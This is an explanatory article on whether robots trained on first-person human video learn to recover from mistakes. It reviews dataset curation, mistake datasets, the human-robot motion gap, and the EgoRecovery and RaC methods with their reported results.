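HumanNet's filters remove clips without meaningful human action and visible motion. They also remove clips with severe blur, static framing, or mostly hidden objects or hands. The software then splits videos wherever the picture changes sharply and cuts them into fixed-length segments.

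When something goes wrong, people often stop, look around, reach out of view or leave to fetch another tool. The filters tend to remove these moments, even though none of these rules depends on whether the person succeeded. The table shows what would probably happen to three events from the shelf-building example, judging by the published rules.

| Event | HubEgo-100K | RoboCap-10k | HumanNet |
|---|---|---|---|
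| The builder pauses to look at the wall | Probably kept if it is short and her hands stay in view | Kept if it is too short to count as idle time | Probably lost if little moves |
| She drops a screw and picks it up | Probably kept, unless she has to search for it | The clip may end when she reaches out of view | Kept only if the uploader left it in, and perhaps split between clips |
| She gives up on a bracket and fetches another | Attempt probably kept, trip probably cut | Attempt may be kept, trip cut | Attempt at risk, because the activity may not look coherent |

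Curation probably removes some failures, recoveries and retries, though far fewer than the editing of a two-minute tutorial does. A small slip that the builder fixes without moving her hands far should survive in both HubEgo-100K and RoboCap-10k, but long repairs are more likely to be cut.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their checks leave idle time, fast motion and hidden hands underrepresented compared with the raw footage. Recoveries can involve fast motion or hidden hands, as when someone lunges for a falling screw or feels for it under a bench. If these are more common in recoveries than in ordinary work, the checks will remove a larger share of the recoveries.

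At least half of RoboCap-10k's clips are also too short to contain a slip and repair that together take 20 seconds. Those clips make up a smaller share of the total hours, because they are the shortest. HubEgo's episodes are much longer. Its catalogue also lists where each episode starts and ends in the original recording, so a researcher can put the episodes back in order and measure the gaps between them. But the catalogue doesn't record what happened during a gap, so a 40-second gap could be a hunt for a screw or a chat with a colleague.

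The filters exist for good reasons, since a policy can't learn much about hands from footage that doesn't show them. Amirian and colleagues describe an experiment by Long and colleagues (2026), who trained a robot policy on robot data together with Ego4D video. With unfiltered clips, the policy did worse than one trained on robot data alone. When they kept only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the footage, it did better. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but they suggest that adding all the raw footage is not a good strategy.

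Curators could still make exceptions. The Sekai2 team ran a separate selection to keep stationary clips that its motion filter would have removed, and a robotics company could do the same for the minute around a suspected slip. Unlike researchers who study YouTube tutorials, these teams made the original recordings. They could calculate the selection ratio described earlier for their own filters by labelling the recoveries in 100 hours of recordings before and after curation.

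### How often people make mistakes and fix them

Several smaller datasets were built to study mistakes and might show how common errors are. Loginova and Keller audited four of them: EgoPER and CaptainCook4D, which cover cooking; Assembly101, in which people put together toy vehicles; and EgoOops, which covers small experiments and construction tasks. They sampled 25 videos from each. Five people then rated the labelled mistakes on several criteria, including whether each one would matter to the procedure if nobody fixed it.

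The last column of the table draws mainly on Bacharidis and Argyros (2025), who reviewed mistake datasets in *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities*.

| Dataset | Steps labelled as mistakes | Labelled mistakes judged to matter | Were the mistakes planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | 37% | 51% | Yes |
| EgoOops | 29% | 72% | Mostly |
| Assembly101 | 41% | 65% | Apparently not |
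| CaptainCook4D | 52% | 74% | Many were |

These percentages don't show how often people make mistakes in ordinary work. Loginova and Keller sampled only videos that contained at least one labelled mistake, and in three of the datasets the researchers had asked for mistakes. The datasets also label mistakes loosely, and only about half of the labels in EgoPER marked something the raters thought would matter.

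Two datasets of unscripted activity give a better, though still very rough, idea of how often people make mistakes. In EPIC-Tent, 29 people wore cameras while putting up a tent outdoors, and Bacharidis and Argyros report that nearly every recording included at least one procedural error. The footage totals a little over 5.4 hours, so there were at least four errors an hour. In the part of Ego-Exo4D with labels for individual steps, only 17 steps in 30 hours are marked as mistakes, or about 0.6 an hour.

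At those rates, 10,000 hours of recording would contain between 6,000 and 40,000 mistakes. Neither end of the range is reliable. People putting up a tent for a study probably make more errors than someone doing a familiar job, while Ego-Exo4D's annotators were mainly naming steps and may have skipped many small slips. Even 6,000 mistakes would be a useful collection if curation kept the repairs.

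Self-corrections are harder to count. EgoPER and EgoOops have a label for them, and later researchers added one to Assembly101, but the definition varies between datasets. In Assembly101, removing a wrongly attached toy part may be labelled as a correct step because it helps to finish the toy. Loginova and Keller note that people in these videos repeatedly attach and detach parts. That makes Assembly101 one of the more promising sources of natural recoveries and retries for robots, although it covers little besides attaching and detaching.

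Labels can also fail to show that a mistake was never corrected. In one CaptainCook4D recording, the cook coats a large bowl with cooking spray instead of a small ramekin. That step has an error label. The later steps count as correct and their descriptions mention the ramekin, but the cook uses the bowl to the end of the video.

Loginova and Keller built PIE-V, which adds artificial mistakes to clean recordings. A planning program selects an error, a language model rewrites the list of steps to fit it, and a video generator replaces the matching footage. Across 50 recordings from Ego-Exo4D, PIE-V added 102 mistakes and 27 corrections, or about one correction for every four mistakes. This ratio does not measure how often people fix their mistakes, because whether the person in the video notices and fixes an error depends on probabilities that the researchers set by hand. They based these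 probabilities on psychological research, not on a count of what people do in video.

### Natural errors and acted ones

The distinction between natural and acted mistakes matters because people may behave differently after each. In one EgoOops video, a person building an electrical circuit puts the batteries in the wrong way round, corrects the error and puts them in again. The video shows a complete failure, recovery and retry, and a robot could learn the hand movements from it whether or not the mistake was scripted.

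But someone who reverses the batteries on purpose already knows what is wrong and has no reason to search for it. A person who does it by accident may switch the circuit on, see that nothing happens, check the wires and only then look at the batteries. That search could be the most useful part for an agent that has to notice its own mistakes.

Viewers can't reliably tell scripted mistakes from unscripted ones. Loginova and Keller's raters scored how likely a real person would be to make each mistake, on a scale from 1 to 5. EgoPER's scripted mistakes scored lowest, at 2.67, but EgoOops, which is also mostly scripted, scored highest, at 3.73, just above Assembly101 at 3.69. A convincing mistake may still be followed by an unnaturally quick repair, which a rating of the mistake alone wouldn't show.

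HoloAssist falls between natural and acted. In its 166 hours of recordings, people do tasks such as assembling objects while an instructor watches through their headset and speaks up when they make a mistake. The mistakes can be natural, but the instructor notices some of them for the person doing the task. A robot trained on the video without the conversation would be learning from examples in which people change course for no visible reason.

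Human demonstrators can also stage recoveries for a robot to learn from, as they did for EgoRecovery. Researchers can then choose which failures appear, but they give up the variety that ordinary work might provide.

### What egocentric video does for robots

The evidence that egocentric video helps robots is good, but it mostly concerns new objects, places and movements. Deng and Zhou trained one model on 1,000 hours of first-person video from HumanNet and another on 100 hours of robot data. They then gave both the same 34 hours of further robot training. The model that started from human video predicted robot actions about as well as the other, and slightly better on several groups of tasks.

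That test gave human video ten times as many hours. *HumanScale* (2026) made a stricter comparison, training models on equal amounts of either human video or robot data, up to 5,000 hours of each, and then giving them all the same robot training. The models that started with human video predicted the actions in unseen robot recordings more accurately. Their lead was largest in situations unlike those in the robot training, including tasks left out of that training. The paper attributes the advantage to the scale, low cost and diversity of human video, and calls the results preliminary.

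In both cases, the measure was how closely a model's predictions matched recorded robot actions. This measure has the same weakness as the software benchmarks that use recorded screenshots, because the model never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, such as a cup it would have knocked over.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) addressed this weakness by letting the policies act in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, where their mistakes had consequences. Policies first trained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded 52.3% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for those first trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Under the benchmark's "random" condition, the figures were 27.6% and 22.4%. As with the software agents, the gain could have come from fewer mistakes instead of better recovery.

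In a smaller experiment, *FloMo* (2026) trained a robot policy with and without about 81 hours of egocentric human video. Average success on unfamiliar tasks was 60% with the video and 7% without it. The policy trained without the video could often start a task but not finish it. In five attempts at each task, it touched a cabinet door twice but never closed it, and grasped a string four times but pulled it properly only once.

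The researchers searched the descriptions of their training data and found no mention of cabinets or strings in the robot data, while the human video included people closing cabinets and pulling string from a spool. The policy had apparently learned these new movements from people. The result is valuable, but the policy might have learned the movements just as well from clean demonstrations.

### The motion gap

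If a robot trained on head-camera footage knocks over a cup and leaves it there, its training videos may not have shown anyone standing a cup back up. Or they may have shown it dozens of times, but the policy couldn't use the examples because a person's quick two-handed save looks nothing like the movement a gripper would need.

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied this second problem using 532 cooking videos from Ego-Exo4D, in which people move naturally without trying to imitate a robot. Several cameras had filmed each scene, so software could compare the views to calculate the right hand's position in three dimensions. This produced 28 hours of unusually accurate hand labels. The researchers trained policies on the human videos and robot demonstrations together, then ran 3,480 trials on a real robot.

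They found that accurate labels weren't enough. The remaining obstacle was what they call the motion gap, the difference between how people naturally move and how the robot has to move. The people and the robot were also doing different tasks, which made the gap worse.

Their argument can be put in a few lines. Many systems try to give a human image o_H and a robot image o_R the same internal description z when they show the same object in the same position:

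f(o_H) = f(o_R) = z

If one shared function g then turns z into an action, the human and the robot must receive the same answer:

g(z) = a_H = a_R

A cook may grab a bowl by the rim while turning towards the sink, whereas a gripper may have to approach it slowly from above. A policy that forces these two actions to match will get at least one of them wrong.

Li and colleagues therefore gave the policy separate layers for human and robot actions, and kept detailed image information instead of reducing each image to a single summary. The table shows the policy's average success on six tasks with 150 robot demonstrations per task.

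| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 12.0% |
| With human video, but each image squeezed into one summary | 14.7% |
| With human video, but shared layers for human and robot actions | 17.5% |
| With human video, but hand positions estimated from one camera | 24.7% |
| With human video and the full method | 41.5% |

The averages are uncertain because results varied a great deal between tasks. The advantage over robot data alone also shrank with 500 robot demonstrations per task, to 66.1% against 53.6%. Still, all the versions with human video used the same 532 videos, with the same slips and repairs, and the benefit ranged from almost none to large depending on how the policy processed the footage. If an agent trained on human video turns out to be brittle, missing recoveries are therefore only one possible cause.

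Poor hand labels are another problem. When Li and colleagues added artificial errors to their accurate labels, success on two tasks fell from 48.3% to 20.0%. Labels for recoveries may be worse than average, because a person fumbling for an object often covers it. Hughes and colleagues say that errors in their hand tracking occur mostly where the fingers are hidden during a tight grasp. A recovery could therefore pass every filter and still train the policy on inaccurate movements.

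One comparison in the study comes close to testing natural footage against staged footage. Policies trained with 145 hours of video from EgoDex, a dataset of tabletop tasks recorded in a laboratory, succeeded 19.4% of the time, less than half the rate with the 28 hours of cooking video. Li and colleagues credit the variety of scenes in the cooking videos. Natural slips and repairs might also have helped, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell.

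On five of the six tasks, every failure the researchers examined in the policies trained only on robot data was a near miss, in which the robot reached the object but was off by a few centimetres. In the same settings, which the researchers had chosen because human video helped there, the policies trained with human video succeeded 82.8% of the time, against 29.2% for the robot-only policies. They take this as a sign that the robot had learned finer movements from people. A robot that missed and tried again would also score better, so it would be worth counting second attempts in the recordings of the trials.

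None of these studies isolates the effect of naturally occurring recoveries. Researchers could do so by making two training sets of equal length from continuous recordings of people at work. One set would keep the recoveries, and the other would replace them with error-free work by the same people. Researchers would train two kinds of policy on each set, one with shared action layers and one with separate layers, and test them by starting the robot in states where something had already gone wrong. If the recoveries helped both kinds of policy, their absence from edited video would be a cause of brittleness. If they helped only the policies with separate layers, robots would need both footage of recoveries and a way to translate it into their own movements.

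## People demonstrating recoveries for a robot: EgoRecovery

EgoRecovery, published in July 2026, comes close to that experiment but uses staged recoveries instead of natural ones. Ge and colleagues set up failures on a table and filmed people fixing them. They then compared robots trained on these videos with robots trained on videos of people doing the same tasks without mistakes.

They collected four types of demonstration for each task:

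- **Robot success (50 demonstrations):** a person teleoperates the robot through the task from an ordinary start.
- **Robot recovery (50):** a person teleoperates the robot out of a failed state.
- **Human success (300):** a person does the task by hand, wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist.
- **Human recovery (300):** a person wearing the same cameras fixes a staged failure by hand.

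### The tasks and their staged failures

The robot had two arms, each with a gripper. The table shows how each failed start looked and which further mistakes ended a trial.

| Task | Failed start | Mistakes that end the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Put a brush into a tube | The arms hold the brush and the tube, but the brush has missed | Knocking over the tube, or dropping the brush out of reach |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan and empty it into a bin | The arms hold the broom and dustpan, and some rubbish is still on the table | Emptying the dustpan too early, or spilling rubbish outside the bin |
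| Fit a round disk into a groove | An arm holds the disk near the groove, out of line | Moving the part with the groove, or dropping the disk out of reach |
| Stack a yellow cube on a green one | An arm hovers over the green cube, with the yellow cube in its gripper or within reach | Moving the green cube, or losing either cube out of reach |

On each task, every policy was tested from the same 20 normal starts and the same 20 failed starts, for a total of 80 trials of each kind. The policies received no signal that anything had gone wrong. A trial lasted up to five minutes, and the finished state had to hold for at least three seconds. The robot could retry most steps, but a trial counted as a failure if the robot returned to its starting pose, because it could otherwise have abandoned the failed attempt and begun again.

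### Why the robot doesn't copy the hand

The motion gap that Li and colleagues found with cooking videos also applies here, because a hand movement that frees a misaligned disk may be wrong for a gripper.

Copying hand movements works in some conditions. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treated the thumb and index finger as a gripper and trained robots on 30 minutes of human video per task, with no robot demonstrations. The robots succeeded in 92.5% of trials on four tasks. However, those trials began from ordinary starts, and the software treats a grasped object as fixed in the hand, which is reasonable for a clean demonstration but wrong when a cup slips.

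Ge and colleagues use the human videos to teach the robot when to correct and by how much, and leave the movements themselves to the robot demonstrations. Their policy works as follows:

1. A shared network processes camera images from either the person or the robot.
2. One output predicts how much correction remains over the next moments. The researchers call this signal "corrective intent".
3. A second output, the gate, predicts the probability that the scene calls for a recovery.
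4. The robot's own action layers choose its joint positions, and the gate controls how strongly the correction signal affects them.
5. Separate action layers predict the person's hand movements. They help to train the shared network, but the robot doesn't use them.

The correction signal consists of four numbers. To calculate the correct values for training, software follows the hand or gripper through the next 8% of the clip, which is about 0.4 seconds of a five-second clip:

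cₖ = ‖ Σ wₖ(ℓ) × (P(ℓ) − P(0)) / s ‖, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

P(ℓ) is the position at point ℓ of the 16 in that window, and P(0) is the position at the window's start. The scale s adjusts for the difference in size between human and robot movements. Each wₖ is a cosine wave, faster for higher k, and the bars mean the length of the resulting three-dimensional vector. The first number mainly reflects how far the hand moves, and the others reflect how the movement is spread over time.

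Taking the length discards the direction. Pulling the brush back three centimetres gives exactly the same four numbers as pushing it forward three centimetres at the same pace. The robot's action layers therefore can't learn which way to move from the human videos, and have to learn it from the robot recoveries.

To train the gate, an annotator marks the moment in each recovery clip when the repair ends and ordinary work resumes. Frames before the mark count as recovery, while later frames and all the success demonstrations count as ordinary work. The gate then adjusts the features H that the robot's final layer uses:

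adjusted H = H + p × (H ⊙ Γ(c) + B(c))

Here p is the gate's probability, c is the predicted correction signal, Γ and B are learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. When p is close to zero, the robot acts as it would without the signal.

### Success from normal and failed starts

Every row in the table includes the 50 robot successes.

| Added demonstrations | Success from normal starts | Success from failed starts |
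|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that clean demonstrations can leave a policy brittle. Those policies completed 30 and 36 of the 80 trials from normal starts, but none from failed starts. The failed starts don't seem to have been harder, since the robot already held its tools and had less of the task left to do. The full method did slightly better from failed starts than from normal ones. But the first two policies learned from only 50 robot demonstrations per task, so the result doesn't show that a policy with much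 more clean data would fail as completely.

Training on human recoveries without robot recoveries led to only 7 successes in 80 trials. The robot's action layers had never received an example of a robot recovering from an error, so even a policy that detected a missed insertion would have had little basis for choosing a corrective movement.

Adding 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate on failed starts from 0% to 52.5%. It also doubled the robot data, and the researchers didn't train a policy on 100 robot successes for comparison. More data of any kind might explain some of the improvement on normal starts. It is less likely to explain the improvement on failed starts, because 300 extra human successes had made no difference there.

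Once the robot recoveries were present, human success videos seemed to help too, and the success rate from failed starts rose to 65.0%. This may be because a robot that has lined up the brush again still has to finish inserting it, and the success videos show that step. But the gain was ten more successes in 80 trials, so it could be due to chance.

### Recovery videos against success videos

The fairest comparison of the two kinds of human footage is between the simple mixes, which use the same training method and the same number of videos. From failed starts, the robot succeeded 57 times with recovery videos and 52 times with success videos. Assuming the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +21 percentage points. The result leans towards recovery videos, but the difference could be due to chance.

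With the full method, recovery videos led to 68 successes, a success rate 20 points higher than with success videos. The gap was between 16 and 21 points at every amount of human video the researchers tried, from 200 to 800 clips per task. Even 800 success videos led to a lower success rate (68.8%) than 200 recovery videos did with the full method (75.0%).

This larger gap could come from the footage or from the way the policy learns from it, because the full method changes both. The 50 robot recoveries could also train a gate and a correction signal without the human recoveries. Ge and colleagues don't report results for a policy that has both and is trained on robot recoveries and human success videos. Those results would show how much of the gap comes from the human recoveries.

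EgoRecovery tests whether the robot uses the correction signal. Setting the signal to zero in the finished policy reduced the success rate for failed starts from 85.0% to 65.0%, while the rate for normal starts stayed at 80.0%. Both figures for failed starts come from the same trained network, so luck in training can't explain the drop. Leaving the signal on all the time, instead of letting the gate control it, reduced the success rate for normal starts to 70.0%, possibly because a robot that is always ready to correct disturbs work that is going well.

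The signal also has to come only from frames that show a repair. Without that restriction, success from failed starts fell to 55.0%, well below the simple mix. To use unscripted head-camera recordings in the same way, somebody would first have to find each failure and mark where its repair ended.

### What the recoveries cost to collect

People recorded an average of 516.5 usable recoveries per hour by hand, compared with 49 by teleoperating the robot. Recording by hand was between 9.8 and 11.4 times as fast on every task. These rates include time for setup, resets and discarded attempts, but apparently not the annotator's time. At the average rates, 300 human recoveries take about 35 minutes and 50 robot recoveries take just over an hour.

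Teleoperated recoveries are slow to collect because someone has to stage each failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the equipment. Other researchers avoid staging failures by taking over a running robot when something goes wrong.

The tenfold advantage probably won't hold everywhere. It is about the same for successes, at 504 per hour by hand and 62 by teleoperation, so it comes mostly from the speed of human hands on short tasks. *HumanEgo* reports a much smaller gap, at about 40 seconds per human demonstration and 60 per teleoperated one. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that human demonstrations were roughly five times as fast. *DexViTac* (2026) gives 275 per hour by hand and 84 by teleoperation, although its average times of 13.1 and 112.3 seconds per demonstration suggest a wider gap.

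Ge and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of collection time between human and robot recoveries. They counted ten human recoveries as taking the same time as one robot recovery, and set the total at the time needed for 80 robot recoveries.

| Robot recoveries | Human recoveries | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 70 | 100 | 70.0% |
| 60 | 200 | 76.2% |
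| 50 | 300 | 85.0% |
| 40 | 400 | 77.5% |
| 30 | 500 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 600 | 75.0% |

Every mixture beat robot recoveries alone. The best split is less certain, because some neighbouring rows differ by only a few trials. In a separate test, 20 robot recoveries led to 35.0% success alone and 52.5% with 100 human recoveries added. The combined set matched the result for 50 robot recoveries and took about 36 minutes to collect instead of 61.

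Human recoveries can therefore replace some robot recoveries, but the 8.8% result without any robot recoveries shows that they can't replace all of them. Other work also suggests that human data can't fully replace robot data. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the UniDex project had almost no success without robot data and found about two human demonstrations worth one robot demonstration. *HumanEgo* is an exception, at least for tasks that go to plan.

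### How far the results reach

Each task has 20 trials, so a single trial changes its success rate by five points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that it takes 57 matched pairs of trials to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. The 80 trials across all four tasks are enough for that, but only when the tasks are combined. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for differences under 10 points.

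The full method beat the simple mix on all four tasks, by two or three trials each. But the researchers trained each policy only once, and a second training run on the same data could produce a somewhat better or worse policy. The paper's confidence intervals don't include that variation.

The failures at test time were also of the same kinds as those in training, though their exact positions were new. For example, a robot that had practised with a brush beside the tube was tested with a brush in a different position beside the tube. Because the failures were staged, the demonstration videos probably leave out the search for what went wrong, as videos of other acted mistakes do.

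A robot's own mistakes may look different from staged ones. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,000 failures that robot-control models had made in a simulator. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks but only 20.8% when it started from these failures. After training that included teleoperated recoveries, it completed 25.4% from failed starts and 96.6% from ordinary ones.

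The ordinary score had little room to rise, but GR00T N1.5, a second model with more room, improved only from 86.5% to 87.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to act from a given failed state doesn't necessarily teach a policy to notice and repair the mistakes it makes during a normal run.

EgoRecovery's results from normal starts are more encouraging. Success rose from 63.8% with human success videos to 71.2% with recovery videos in the simple mix, and to 80.0% with the full method. Some of the extra successes may be runs in which the robot missed, recovered and tried again. Ge and colleagues don't report how often that happened, although they could count it from their videos of the trials.

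The simulated failures also included harder problems than the staged ones. In the mildest, the robot only had to repeat a missed grasp, while in the most severe it had to clear away an object that its mistake had left in the way. None of the six models tested succeeded in more than 13% of the most severe cases in any group of tasks. The staged failures in EgoRecovery are closer to the mild end, and trials end when the robot knocks over the tube or moves the green cube. Ge and colleagues say that human recoveries can't replace robot data for entirely new recovery skills, so a robot would probably need its own demonstrations of standing a tube back up before videos of people doing it could help much.

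## Human takeovers that teach a robot to retry: RaC

Recoveries can also come from a robot's own mistakes instead of staged ones. In RaC, a method Hu and colleagues published in September 2025, a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it is about to fail. The person backs the robot out and then finishes the step.

### How rare recoveries are in robot data

In a 1% sample of DROID, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. If the sample had 760 episodes (1% of 76,000), those shares correspond to 28 and 126 episodes. With so few recoveries in the sample, the true share of episodes containing one could be from about 2.6% to 5.3%.

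The episodes in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) last less than 17 seconds on average, which leaves little time for recovery. The researchers also released about 16,000 attempts that the operators marked as unsuccessful, but didn't count them in the dataset's stated size. An engineer who trains only on the 76,000 successes drops about 17% of the recordings, including any in which the operator repaired one mistake and then made another.

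Hu and colleagues think the shortage of recoveries helps explain why some robot skills stop improving as demonstrations are added. Their main example is hanging a shirt on a hanger, where more than 5,000 demonstrations led to a success rate of about 75%. Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) reported that result in *ALOHA Unleashed*. They trained a two-armed robot on 8,658 demonstrations, 5,345 of which began with the shirt laid flat, and the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials that began the same way.

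Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on different amounts of the data. When the shirts started flat, it succeeded 85% of the time with half the demonstrations and 75% with all of them, so the second half seems not to have helped. Doubling the demonstrations raised success from 20% to 70% when the shirts started crumpled.

These demonstrations did teach some recovery. Zhao and colleagues saw retries in every task they tried, and their robot sometimes replaced a shirt that had fallen off the hanger. RaC therefore increases a behaviour that ordinary teleoperation already teaches to some extent.

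### Recover first, then correct

RaC works in rounds:

1. People teleoperate the robot through the whole task, and the engineers train a first policy on these demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task while a person holding virtual-reality controllers watches. If failure looks imminent, the person presses a button and takes over the arms.
3. The person moves the robot back to a familiar state. An overlay on the camera picture shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
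4. From there, the person completes the current step.
5. The episode ends, even if the task has more steps.
6. The engineers add the person's actions to the dataset, train a new policy and start the next round.

If the hanger misses the collar, for example, the person pulls it back and inserts it again. The dataset leaves out the robot's actions before the takeover, so the next policy doesn't learn to copy the miss. It includes the robot's actions only when the robot finishes the whole task without help.

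RaC ends the episode after the takeover because, if the person handed back control, the robot would start the next step from a position that the person had helped to create and that the robot might rarely reach by itself. In simulation, Hu and colleagues found that performance improved faster with additional data when they ended episodes after the takeover.

Earlier takeover methods left the choice of repair to the person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed a well-known one, *HG-DAgger*, by adapting DAgger for a car that had to weave between stationary cars. They argued that people steer badly when they can't feel the effects of their steering, as when an expert only labels what the learner should have done. With their method, the driver takes full control when the car gets into danger and keeps it until the car is safe. Only the driver's actions go into the dataset. In simulation,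 this led to fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger or behaviour cloning with similar amounts of data.

In the original version of this approach, drivers guided the car back to a safe region, so Hu and colleagues' description of it as collecting corrections isn't strictly true. A driver can return to the lane while still moving forward, but a person with a hanger halfway into a collar has to choose between pulling it out and pushing on.

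Given that choice, people mostly continued the task instead of recovering first. In the simulated task, takeovers without RaC's recover-first rule contained between 3 and 10 frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio was between 1 and 2.

DROID has a similar imbalance, with 4.5 times as many episodes containing a correction as containing a recovery. Skilled people may prefer small adjustments even when nobody will edit the recording. Raw video of their work would include what an editor cuts, but it might still contain few recoveries.

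### Why going back can be easier

Hu and colleagues argue that many tasks have a wide range of acceptable starting states and a narrow range of acceptable results. The robot can hold the hanger almost anywhere above the shirt before inserting it, but the hanger has to end up inside the collar. Returning to a starting state takes less precision than completing the task, so a policy should need fewer examples to learn how to return.

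Going back also lets the robot reuse its earlier training. The original demonstrations already show how to insert a hanger from above the shirt, and each new takeover adds another example. If people instead correct the robot from wherever it got stuck, every unfamiliar position may require a slightly different movement.

Jasmine Li, one of the researchers, told Tech Briefs that people make "minuscule corrections" when inserting a hanger, but that the team suspected a robot would learn better from larger ones.

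*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support from a simulated benchmark. A robot-control model continued from 200 states in which a run had gone wrong and completed the task 64.4% of the time. When it started 30 steps earlier, before most of the trouble had built up, it succeeded 74.0% of the time. Handing control to a separately trained correction policy for 30 steps gave a success rate of 71.2%. However, the simulator restored the earlier state directly, whereas a real robot has to get back there by itself.

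Going back can be harder than continuing. A crooked screw with a damaged head may be harder to remove than to drive in, and some failures are permanent.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and that the robot can undo a failed attempt with probability r. It gets another attempt only if it fails and then recovers, which happens with probability q = (1 − p) × r. With up to n attempts:

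chance of success = p × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

If half of attempts succeed and the robot can undo nine in ten failures, q is 0.45. The chance of success within three attempts is then 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.101, or about 83%. The table shows how much this chance depends on r when p is 50%.

| Attempts allowed | Half of failures can be undone | Nine in ten can be undone | All can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
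| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 66% | 83% | 88% |
| No limit | 67% | 91% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues say that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries. This is true only in the last column. If the robot can undo nine in ten failures, one run in eleven still ends in a failure it can't undo, no matter how many attempts it gets.

Recovering and retrying help more in long tasks, because one failed step can spoil the rest. RaC's shirt-hanging task has five steps. If all five were equally hard, a robot with one attempt at each would need a 95% success rate per step to complete 78% of runs. If it had up to three attempts at each step and could undo nine in ten failures, it would need a success rate of only about 74% per attempt.

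The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose half the shirts have loose collars and half have tight ones, and the robot succeeds on 90% of attempts with loose collars and 10% with tight ones. Its first attempts still succeed half the time. But with up to three attempts, and if it can undo nine in ten failures, it would succeed with about 99% of the loose collars and 25% of the tight ones. The average is 62%, compared with the formula's 83%, because most of the retries are on tight collars, where the robot usually fails.

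Repeated failure for the same reason seems to be common. On the RoboTwin benchmark, Li and colleagues restarted each of four policies from states where it had failed. The policies recovered 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy for each set of states succeeded 58% to 70% of the time. The gap is exaggerated because the researchers had discarded states from which the original policy went on to recover. Still, the results show that a state can be recoverable even when the policy that led to it keeps failing.

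RaC could help here because each takeover includes a successful attempt as well as the return. If the robot keeps missing tight collars, people will take over more often on those and show it how to insert the hanger.

### Shirts, lids and takeaway boxes

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation.

| Task | Steps | Rounds of takeovers | Test trials |
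|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a child's shirt | Lift the hanger, pass it to the other gripper, insert it into each side of the collar, hang it on the rack | 6 | 60 |
| Seal an airtight container | Grasp the lid, place it, snap two tabs, turn the container, snap the other two | 10 | 60 |
| Pack a burger | Take one box, pick up a spatula, scoop the burger, put it in the box, nudge it into place, close the lid, tuck in the tab | 9 | 60 |
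| Assemble blocks (simulation) | Insert a block into a socket, put a second socket on top, move the assembly to a platform | 4 | 100 |

After training on five hours of data, the robot successfully hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials. A two-hour uncut video on Hu and colleagues' project page shows 48 successes in 60 trials, or 80%. The robot sometimes misses the left side of the collar several times in one run before getting the hanger in. The researchers plot the success rates for the other three tasks but don't state the final figures.

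Hu and colleagues say that RaC needed about a tenth as much data as earlier work. RaC's 78.3% success rate over 60 trials is too close to the earlier project's 75% over 20 trials to tell them apart, so the claim depends on how many hours of data each project used. Hu and colleagues estimated 89 hours for the earlier project by assuming that each of its 5,345 easy demonstrations lasted a minute. But Zhao and colleagues found that half the episodes in a random quarter of the full dataset were shorter than 29 seconds.

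If the demonstrations averaged 35 seconds, all 8,658 would total about 84 hours, and the half that was enough for 85% success would total about 42. RaC's five hours would still be much less, though the reduction would perhaps be closer to eightfold. The two projects also used different robots and models, which could account for some of the difference.

Hu and colleagues' comparison in their own laboratory is fairer. On shirt hanging, RaC matched the performance of ordinary demonstrations with half the data or less. It also did better than their version of HG-DAgger, which did better than ordinary demonstrations. The comparison covers only one real task because collecting enough full demonstrations for the other two would have required too many resources.

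The five-hour human total also excludes runs in which the robot succeeds without help, although these runs enter the training data and someone has to watch them in case the robot fails.

### More recoveries, more success

Hu and colleagues counted the recoveries in the robot's successful runs to find out whether it benefits from retrying. Policies from later rounds made more recoveries per successful run and also succeeded more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. The researchers compare this with language models that do better when they reason and backtrack for longer.

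The correlation doesn't show that the extra recoveries caused the extra successes. Later policies had trained on more data of every kind, including more examples of completing each step. The count also leaves out failed runs, in which a robot might have recovered many times.

In simulation, successful runs took longest with RaC, less time with HG-DAgger, and the least with policies trained on full demonstrations. This fits the idea that RaC policies succeed partly by backing up and trying again. However, one of the longer successes by the demonstration-trained policies involved no recovery. The arms kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in.

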